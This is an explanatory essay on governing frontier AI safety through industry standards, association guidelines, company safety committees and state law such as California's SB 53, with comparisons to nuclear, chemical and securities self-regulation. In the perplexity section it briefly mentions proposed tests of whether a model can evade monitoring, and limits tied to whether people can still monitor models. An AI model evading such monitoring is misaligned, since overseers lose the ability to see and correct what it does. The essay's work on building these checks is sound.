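# Industry standards, association guidelines and company safety committees as tools for governing AI safety

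## What industry standards, association guidelines and company committees are

Companies that build advanced AI systems make most of the decisions about how safe those systems must be before public release. They choose which dangers to test for, which results count as alarming, and who in the company may hold a product back. Industry standards, association guidelines and company committees are tools for making these decisions systematically instead of case by case. A standard or guideline describes what a careful developer should do, and a company committee applies it to a particular model. Outside auditors sometimes check the result. Governments write these standards and guidelines into law or rely on them in place of law.

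These tools matter because often little else governs the strongest AI systems. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI, such as US regulation of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act. Rost included the leading developers' voluntary commitments on the view that they are what actually governs the most capable systems, but rated their institutional design the weakest of the six. The ratings are one analyst's judgment, but the claim that voluntary commitments govern these systems in practice is hard to dispute in the United States, where Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law.

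### The vocabulary

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time it is built. Since that level keeps rising, anyone who writes a rule for frontier models has to decide which models count. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association, meaning a body that companies in one industry fund and govern. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model relative to other models, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. OpenAI's o3 met that definition when it came out in April 2025 but no longer does, because better models have now been on the market for more than a year.

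Lawmakers have tended to prefer a fixed number. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. A fixed number is easier to check than a relative ranking, but developers can get around it. As Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training*, a developer can train a model with less computation and make up the difference by letting it compute longer each time it answers.

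A standard is a written specification, agreed by a recognised process, against which someone can check a product or organisation. For example, ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, specifies how an organisation should manage the risks of its AI work. A company may use a standard as guidance, or it may be certified, which means that an outside body has confirmed that it meets the standard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform the company's approach, and reports certification for ISO 27001, an older standard on information security.

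Guidelines are published advice that no one is obliged to follow. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* separates tests of what a model can do with its safeguards off from tests of what still gets past them when they are on. Best practice is a looser term for a way of working that informed practitioners agree on and recommend, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. The Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* draws on interviews and workshops with Forum members' safety experts, and acknowledges that researchers had little scientific consensus to rely on.

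Self-regulation covers rules that companies write and enforce for themselves, alone or together. The usual AI example is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to required safeguards and decisions. In co-regulation, industry writes the detailed rules and the state gives them legal force or oversees them. In California, for example, large developers write their own safety frameworks, and the state can fine a developer that violates its framework.

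Two kinds of committee apply these rules inside a company. A steering committee, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, is a standing group of managers, sometimes with outside advisers, that directs or approves safety decisions. A board safety committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, consists of directors who oversee safety, ideally independently of management.

### Who can bind whom

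The International Organization for Standardization cannot require AI developers to follow its standards. A standard becomes binding only when someone else makes it so, for instance when a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a statute. EU law often uses an intermediate approach called a presumption of conformity, under which a company that follows a recognised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding law unless someone shows otherwise.

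An association can bind only the companies that join it, and only as far as they agree to be bound. According to its *Membership* criteria, the Frontier Model Forum required applicants to show that their safety reviews could delay or suspend the deployment of a model. It also required them to promise at least three years of financial support.

Directors have much firmer control, but only over their own company. A board can order it to withhold a model and can dismiss a chief executive who refuses. The board cannot stop a competitor from releasing an equivalent model the following week, which is one reason companies that want to be cautious look for rules their rivals will also follow.

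A state can bind everyone in its territory, including foreign companies that do business there. OpenAI's structure reflects this, in that its US operating company is responsible for complying with California's law and a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Irish subsidiary's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes.

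A government may also ask companies to act without requiring them to. President Trump did this in June 2026 with an executive order that invited developers to let officials examine new models before release. The final order provided for 30 days of voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

### One rule, from association paper to law

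The rule that a developer should test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it now exists in all of these forms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's members do this testing. The tests are meant to find out whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own.

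The least demanding method compares the new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe, and takes days. If the comparison is inconclusive, testers check the new model for specific skills that would-be attackers need but lack, such as laboratory technique, which can take up to a couple of weeks. The most demanding method simulates the attack by having novices attempt a safe stand-in for the real steps, some with the model's help and some without. The testers then measure how much the model raises the success rate.

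At this stage the rule is soft. The Forum says repeatedly in its paper that "developers may adapt these approaches" to their own circumstances. It also accepts that a developer may start some limited deployments while testing continues if early signs point to minimal risk. A developer that skips the tests altogether might find it harder to join the Forum, but faces no other consequence.

The advice becomes a firmer commitment when a company writes it into its own policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to running a set of automated evaluations on every covered model before deployment. Covered models include every frontier model it plans to release, as well as AI agents meant only for internal use if they are a substantial advance on what existed before.

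OpenAI also defined which results would count as dangerous. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Any employee can report violations of the policy, and the company promises to investigate and take proportionate corrective action. The policy therefore has a formal enforcement process, but OpenAI writes the rules, investigates its own violations and can change the policy when it likes.

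OpenAI sends the test results to its Safety Advisory Group, which can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. If the model has crossed one, the group also reviews the safeguards and recommends for or against deployment, but it cannot block a release. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision, and may decide without the group. A chief executive who overrides the group therefore stays within the policy. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions. Within the company, only the board can overrule leadership, and to do so it must learn of the decision and be willing to reverse it.

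A law can let someone outside a company enforce its safety commitments. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to post a report before making a new frontier model available to others, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *California Enacts SB 53*. The law largely leaves the choice of tests to the companies, but a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The state's Attorney General enforces the law.

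OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 as its framework under this law, and repeated in it the promise to evaluate models before deployment. A state official can now take the company to court for skipping a test that was only a suggestion in the Forum's paper.

It is less clear how much this adds. A million dollars is a small sum to a company that was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), though a public lawsuit would also hurt the company in other ways.

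The legal document and the older policy also differ in what they cover. The *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The document OpenAI wrote for regulators includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also covers the harmful manipulation of people, which OpenAI handles outside the *Preparedness Framework*. For that risk, the company expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing before it. OpenAI (2026) keeps internal practices that go beyond legal requirements in the *Preparedness Framework*, so breaching them would probably not lead to the fine.

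### How the tools developed

In the late 2010s, companies and international bodies mostly published broad ethical principles, such as the AI Principles that the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, adopted in 2019. In July 2023, many leading developers made more specific commitments, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, and the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* later included these practices in its guidance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum that same month. OpenAI issued the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* that December, and by April 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft also had frameworks. Governments also passed binding laws. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and on 29 September 2025 California's governor, who had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, signed SB 53, the first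 US law on frontier AI safety (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as recent or pending state laws. The Trump administration, by contrast, revoked a 2023 order that had required developers to report their largest training runs. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on safety controls, which creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

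### The basic case for and against

People who favour these tools argue that the engineers who build frontier models know them best and can examine a model months before any outsider sees it. They can also revise a guideline in weeks, while a legislature may need years to amend a statute, by which time the models in question are obsolete. Critics reply that the companies judging whether a model is safe also profit from releasing it. A voluntary rule usually carries no penalty, so companies may abandon it when it becomes expensive to follow. It also does not apply to developers that never signed up, who may be the ones that most need it.

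## Writing a standard or guideline that can be tested

The wording of a voluntary rule partly determines whether anyone can enforce it. If a rule tells developers to test "appropriately" before release, a developer that ran one quick test can say it complied, and an auditor has little basis to disagree. If the rule names the test and the required result, the auditor can check whether the developer met it. Drafters know this but often settle for vague wording because it is easier to agree on and nobody is sure yet which tests are right for AI.

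### From scope to revision

Drafters first set the scope of an AI rule by deciding which models it covers and when in a model's life it begins to apply. Most early rules took effect at a model's public release, which may now be too late. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced AI, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are emerging earlier, while companies are still developing their models.

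The next decision is who sits on the drafting group. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, which send experts to the group. Many of these experts work for companies in the industry concerned. An industry association can skip the national bodies and ask its members' staff to write the text.

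The group then writes a draft and seeks consensus on it. ISO defines consensus as general agreement, which need not be unanimous, without sustained opposition from any important interest. ISO also holds formal votes, in which a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

ISO takes about three years to turn a proposal into a published standard, and then reviews each standard at least every five years. Under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, a model stops being a frontier model once better ones have been in wide use for a year, so several generations of models can lose that status while a committee writes one standard. An association can publish in months, but it usually hears from fewer people who might object.

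### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the International Electrotechnical Commission, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a standard for management systems, meaning the policies, roles and records through which an organisation runs its AI work. It applies to a hospital that buys scheduling software as much as to a frontier developer. The first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions, and the other seven hold the requirements:

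- Clause 4, context: the organisation works out whom its AI activities affect and decides which of those activities the management system will cover.
- Clause 5, leadership: top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for carrying it out.
- Clause 6, planning: the organisation assesses its AI risks, decides how to treat them, and assesses how its systems could affect individuals and society.
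- Clause 7, support: it provides money and competent staff, and keeps documents.
- Clause 8, operation: it carries out the planned assessments and repeats them at set intervals or after significant changes.
- Clause 9, performance evaluation: it monitors results, runs internal audits, and has top managers review the findings.
- Clause 10, improvement: it corrects failures and deals with their causes.

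An annex adds 38 controls, one of which is to document how the organisation tests its systems and against what criteria. The organisation has to justify in writing each control it adopts or leaves out.

An auditor can check all of this, which is why companies can obtain certification against the standard. But no clause specifies a dangerous capability, a required test or a limit on risk. A company that accepted a very high risk could probably still conform if it carefully documented the decision. Clause 4 also lets the company decide what the system covers, so a certificate may cover one product and leave out the model that outsiders worry about.

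### What the Frontier Model Forum publishes

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance is much closer to the technical problem. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum's four founding companies in 2024. The Forum's stated mandates are to identify best practices and support standards development, to advance research, and to help industry share information with governments, academics and civil society. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. This could improve the guidance, since a company drafting alone knows only about its own incidents.

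The Forum publishes short issue briefs on single questions and longer technical reports. Its report on capability assessments recommends starting with a low-effort comparison of scores and running trials with novices only if doubt remains. A tester could use this advice, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 would only prompt the tester to write a plan. Each developer still has to decide how similar the scores must be to be reassuring, and how much help to a novice is too much.

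The Forum calls the report a snapshot of current practices. That is a reasonable start in a young field, but a guideline that describes what members already do will rarely show that any of them is falling short.

### Process, performance and technical rules

ISO/IEC 42001 consists almost entirely of process rules, which require an organisation to have a procedure and follow it. An outsider can check compliance by reading records and interviewing staff, without access to the model. The outsider learns whether the company followed its procedures, but may learn very little about whether the model is safe.

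A performance rule sets a result and leaves the method to the company. Aviation regulators, for example, expect any failure that would destroy a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such a rate because they have long records of how often parts fail. AI developers have no comparable records of how often a model helps someone make a biological weapon. An outsider checking whether a company had met a rule like "keep the yearly chance of catastrophe below one in a million" would mostly be checking the company's guesses.

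A technical rule specifies which test or safeguard a developer must use. It is the easiest kind of rule to verify, because an outsider with access to the model can repeat the test and compare results. It also becomes outdated the fastest, and it is the easiest to satisfy without making the model safer, because a developer can prepare the model for a known test.

Drafters therefore tend to need a mix of requirements. A body meant to hold companies to a rule, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would want a technical test to provide evidence, a performance limit to judge the result against, and enough process requirements to establish who was responsible.

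### Rewriting a vague clause

Suppose a draft guideline contains this clause:

> Developers should carry out appropriate testing for dangerous capabilities before releasing a powerful model.

Almost every term leaves room for argument. The clause does not define a powerful model or a dangerous capability, "appropriate" is a matter of opinion, and nobody in particular has to do anything. A testable version for one danger might read as follows, with figures that are only illustrative:

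> The developer must run the biology trial in Annex A on every new model that scores higher on the Annex B question set than any model it has already cleared. In the trial, 300 novices use the model while attempting a safe stand-in for making a pathogen, and another 300 attempt the same task with only an internet search. The model passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates is below 10 percentage points. The head of safety testing must sign the results and send them to the board's safety committee at least 14 days before anyone outside the development team uses the model.

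A score now triggers the trial, so the developer cannot avoid it by calling a model a minor update. The trial is the test, with the 10-point limit as its pass mark. The deadline falls before internal use because, as the AI Security Institute points out, risks arise during development. The head of safety testing is responsible for the task, and an auditor can ask that person for the signed results.

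The wording of the pass mark affects how large a trial a developer has reason to run. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without the model and 12% succeed with it. With 300 people in each group, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 7 percentage points, and the model passes. With 100 in each group and the same success rates, the upper end rises to almost 11 points, and the model fails. The developer therefore has a reason to run a large trial. If the clause instead required "no statistically significant difference", the developer would have a reason to run a small one, because a small trial is less likely to detect a difference.

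The new clause still has weaknesses. A trial with 600 volunteers is slow and expensive, and a company might hold down the model's score on the question set instead of running one. The stand-in task may be easier or harder than the real one. Choosing 10 points is also a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, which more careful drafting cannot settle, but people who disagree with the number can now argue about it openly.

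### Choosing what to measure: the perplexity proposal

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly over a measure that the whole industry might use. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the shared measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had proposed it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

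Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose that the four tokens that actually come next had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, so on average the model was as unsure as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. For N tokens the formula is

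perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1 and have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published scores are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models. Stanciuc calls these scores perplexity, but they must be log-perplexity, since perplexity cannot fall below 1.

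In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. Pachocki believes that most later techniques harness the intelligence this stage produces, so perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, should track the underlying progress. Perplexity also has an advantage over the computation thresholds that lawmakers use, because it stays the same if a company finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar point from an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

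Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Kaplan supported the argument with OpenAI's own loss figures, set beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of what models can do. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers:

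| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities. A limit set just above GPT-4.5's loss would have blocked that model while allowing the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with near-identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also worries that companies barred from improving pretraining could put more effort into reinforcement learning, possibly with less safe results.

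Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between companies. In the example above, the model gave the four-token passage a probability of 1/256, so its perplexity was 4. If another company's software cut the same passage into eight tokens and its model gave the passage the same probability, the perplexity would be the eighth root of 256, which is 2. The score would halve with no improvement in prediction. Measuring per character instead of per token would fix this. But the companies also use different test texts, and a fair comparison would need a common text that none of them had trained on. Kaplan accepts that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable for now, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had little held-out text to measure on.

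A perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if findings from open-weight models carry over to the leading companies. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure that this would hold for the leading companies, particularly if a limit pushed them to work harder on everything except pretraining.

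Setting the number would also be hard. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. If he is right, a drafting group could not know in advance which score corresponds to expert-level hacking, for example.

Kaplan's evidence seems decisive against a limit on loss alone. Anthropic is a competitor and calculated the capability scores itself, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is wide enough that the choice of index hardly matters. Pachocki, however, asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two may disagree less than they seem to. Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures.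 This combination would probably track danger better than loss alone, but drafters would have to define three measures, and each would raise its own disputes.

Faisal also describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that avoids some of these disputes. Companies would wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. An auditor could check this mostly by comparing the training date with access logs, although someone would still have to define "frontier-advancing".

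The OpenAI proposal includes a measure, but Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. They would tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models are doing, which also needs a test. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

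### Looking for agreement among experts

Before writing a rule, drafters can ask what informed people already agree on. Schuett and colleagues did this for frontier AI in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), before any developer had published a frontier safety framework. They sent a survey to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should adopt each of 50 practices.

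On average, respondents agreed with all 50 practices. For five of them, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly: assessing risks before deployment, evaluating dangerous capabilities, commissioning outside audits of models, restricting how people may use a model, and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Respondents from the AI companies agreed more, on average, than those from universities or civil society.

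The survey helped to show that these practices were not fringe ideas, and most of the leading developers later wrote several of them into their policies. It is less useful for deciding what a standard should contain. The researchers chose whom to invite, and those who replied may have been unusually sympathetic. The statements were also general. People can easily agree that companies should evaluate dangerous capabilities, but the same 51 respondents might have disagreed sharply over a 10-point pass mark.

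The AI Security Institute is now trying to reach that level of detail. On 12 October 2026, three weeks after the UK prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for secure and transparent AI development, it set out the technical practices and controls that it considers most urgent. It plans to develop them with companies and other governments as best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". Working in this order lets people try out a practice before a committee fixes it in a standard.

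The institute has three years of experience testing frontier models, but it says it does not seek to mandate requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute also has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on their goodwill. That could make it reluctant to recommend something the largest developers strongly dislike.

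Other groups are working on narrower questions. In July 2026, government institutes from ten jurisdictions, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, completed their first joint guidance on evaluating AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) wrote guidance on model specs, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. They found little independent advice on the subject, and their guidance also lists eight open problems.

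### How standards go wrong

A group that needs everyone's agreement tends to adopt wording that its least willing member can accept. Phrases such as "where appropriate" and "developers may adapt" are one sign of this, but a better sign is that every member already complies on the day of publication. Flexible wording sometimes reflects unsettled science, in which case the drafters can say which questions are open and set a date for returning to them.

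One remedy is to grade companies' performance instead of only passing or failing them. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter whose signatories include Oxfam and Transparency International, warns that simple pass/fail schemes can entrench the status quo. The letter is mainly about climate and other corporate standards, but its concern also applies to the biology clause above, since a developer that reached 9 points would have no reason to aim for 3. The clause's drafters could lower the limit on a fixed schedule, or require companies to publish their results as well as whether they passed.

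A standard can also fail if the group that writes it is dominated by the companies it is meant to restrain. These companies employ many of the people who understand the technology and can pay them to attend years of meetings, which a small charity usually cannot. Warning signs include undisclosed funding and membership categories so broad that an industry consultant counts as an independent expert. The open letter asks standards bodies to publish their funding, define each category of participant, and keep industry out of choosing the non-industry members. It also asks them to explain why they rejected particular comments, which would let outsiders see whose objections changed the text.

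The Frontier Model Forum would struggle to meet these principles because it is, by design, a body of developers. Its technical advice could still be right, but someone else should probably set the pass marks, since each member would gain from lenient ones.

Finally, a text can be out of date by the time it appears. Work on ISO/IEC 42001 began before ChatGPT existed, though the standard has stayed fairly current because it includes so little about technology. More specific texts are at greater risk of becoming outdated. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Faisal reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. If Anthropic counts operations as the law does, most of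 its new models may fall outside the definition.

Drafters can reduce this risk by keeping the lasting duties in the main text and putting tests and numbers in an annex that a smaller group may revise each year. ISO also has a type of document that is faster to produce, the Publicly Available Specification, which needs only a simple majority of the committee and expires after at most six years. California took a weaker precaution. From 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but changing the definition still takes a new law.

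## Making an industry body enforce its rules on members

Once an industry body has written a testable rule, it still has to get members to follow it when doing so costs them money. The Frontier Model Forum has largely avoided this problem by publishing advice. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a separate body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set standards for testing models. The effect of those standards will depend on what the Authority can do to members that ignore them. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities and stockbrokers faced the same problem decades ago, and their experience gives some idea of what works.

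### Why voluntary rules are hard to enforce

When one AI developer is careful, its competitors benefit too, because a disaster involving any company's model would probably bring bad publicity and stricter laws for all of them. Each company therefore wants the others to test thoroughly. But a company that skips its own tests still gets most of the benefit of everyone else's care, which economists call free riding.

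Suppose there are five developers, and thorough testing costs each of them $40 million. Each company that tests spares the industry $100 million in expected damage, or $20 million per company. If all five test, each gains 5 × 20 − 40 = $60 million. If one company skips its tests while the other four test, it gains 4 × 20 = $80 million. Each company does better by skipping whatever the others do, but if they all skip, none of them gains anything.

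A voluntary body may also attract the wrong members, a problem known as adverse selection. Customers and politicians cannot easily see how careful a company is, so they may treat membership as a sign of safety. Companies with poor reputations benefit most from that sign, and they can join without changing much if nobody checks what they do. Once outsiders notice that membership means little, careful companies have less reason to join.

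### When following the rule pays

Consider a developer that could release a model two months early by skipping a required test. If it cares only about money, it will run the test when

chance of detection × loss if caught > gain from releasing early

Suppose a company would gain $200 million by skipping a test and releasing early. If the industry body has a one-in-four chance of noticing and the fine is $100 million, the expected fine is only $25 million, so the company skips the test. The other rows of the table show what happens when the body or a legislature changes these conditions.

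| Situation | Gain from skipping ($m) | Chance of detection | Loss if caught ($m) | Expected loss ($m) | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 25% | 100 | 25 | No |
| Inspectors work inside the company | 200 | 90% | 100 | 90 | No |
| Inspectors, and a larger fine | 200 | 90% | 300 | 270 | Yes |
| Inspectors, and a faster test | 60 | 90% | 100 | 90 | Yes |
| Company loses the right to sell the model | 200 | 25% | 5,000 | 1,250 | Yes |

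With a $100 million fine, better inspection alone cannot deter cheating, because even certain detection would cost the company only half of what it gained. California's $1 million fine would barely reduce the incentive to cheat. Faster tests reduce what a company gains by cheating, which is one reason to spend money on making tests quicker and cheaper.

A penalty also works only if the company cannot escape it. Members of a voluntary body can resign, so the body cannot penalize them by more than membership is worth to them. This is probably the most important limit on an industry body. If membership brings a company $50 million in goodwill, a $300 million fine will make it leave.

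The calculation is far from complete, because nobody knows the real chance of detection and companies also respond to embarrassment and pressure from their own staff. The nuclear industry has made particular use of embarrassment.

### Evidence from other industries

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's main association later launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning that every member had to adopt. In its early years, members reported their own progress, and the association did not require outside checks or punish members that fell behind.

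In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They tracked about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, comparing each facility's toxic releases with the amount expected for its size and industry. Members tended to be dirtier than non-members, which fits adverse selection. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members and probably more slowly.

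Later work found mixed results. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. But in a companion paper, they estimated that the programme cut members' accidents by more than two-thirds. One plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, a weak AI industry body might still help prevent failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of a model, but do less to prevent harm to others.

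Nuclear power is the best-known success. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, US utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every utility with a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees describes how it works in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO sends teams that include engineers from other utilities to inspect each plant, and grades it from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run utility has to face peers who know its grade. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

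INPO also has a government regulator behind it. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the utility's board a scathing assessment of its managers, and the utility's top two executives soon left. According to Rees, INPO's peer pressure worked partly because the Commission could impose much harsher penalties.

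Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per US reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the Commission tightened its own rules over the same period, and no comparable group of reactors stayed outside INPO. Rees's evidence is therefore more useful for explaining how INPO influenced utilities than for measuring how much safer it made them.

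Like ISO/IEC 42001, the environmental management standard ISO 14001 requires procedures rather than particular results, and outside auditors check those procedures. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,700 US facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. After adjusting for the kinds of facility that seek certification, they found that certified facilities complied better with the Act. Certification also had commercial value, since Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to obtain it.

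This is mildly encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, because it suggests that outside audits of procedures can change behaviour. But the facilities already had to meet legal pollution limits, and their management systems helped them do so. A developer certified to ISO/IEC 42001 often has no comparable legal limit.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices US brokers and has the strongest powers of the four. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit, funded by member fees, that writes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes. Its powers come from the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress amended in 1938 to let brokers' associations register with the government and discipline their members. Almost every firm that trades securities with the public must join.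 The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and a firm that loses at the SEC can appeal to a federal court.

A firm that FINRA expels can no longer do most kinds of brokerage business in the United States. In 2018, FINRA expelled 16 firms, barred 386 people from the industry and imposed $61 million in fines. In 2021, it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, its largest penalty up to then.

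FINRA still misses or tolerates a lot of misconduct. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that about 7% of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year.

### What the successes share, and where AI differs

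Under INPO, ISO 14001 and FINRA, someone from outside the company checks on it, and a company that fails can lose cheaper insurance (INPO), a certificate that customers want (ISO 14001) or the right to do business (FINRA). Each also operates alongside a government agency with its own powers. Responsible Care did too, but in its early years it had neither outside checks nor real penalties. Four cases are too few to show which feature matters most, but the calculation above also gives reason to expect that outside checks and penalties matter.

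AI companies differ from nuclear utilities in ways that make INPO hard to copy. In the 1980s most US utilities were regional monopolies, so they lost little by letting each other's engineers inspect their plants. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see valuable trade secrets. An AI body would therefore need neutral inspectors, who are scarce because AI companies employ most of the people who can do the work. The utilities had also just lived through Three Mile Island, which showed them that one operator's mistake could threaten the whole industry.

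Safety is also harder to measure in AI than in nuclear power, where INPO could count shutdowns and radiation doses. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations piece by three former officials and policy researchers, argues that frontier AI has no settled science of assessment and that a single certification means little for a system that keeps changing. An AI body would also hold information that FINRA never handles, such as how well an unreleased model can carry out cyberattacks, and would be a prime target for foreign spies.

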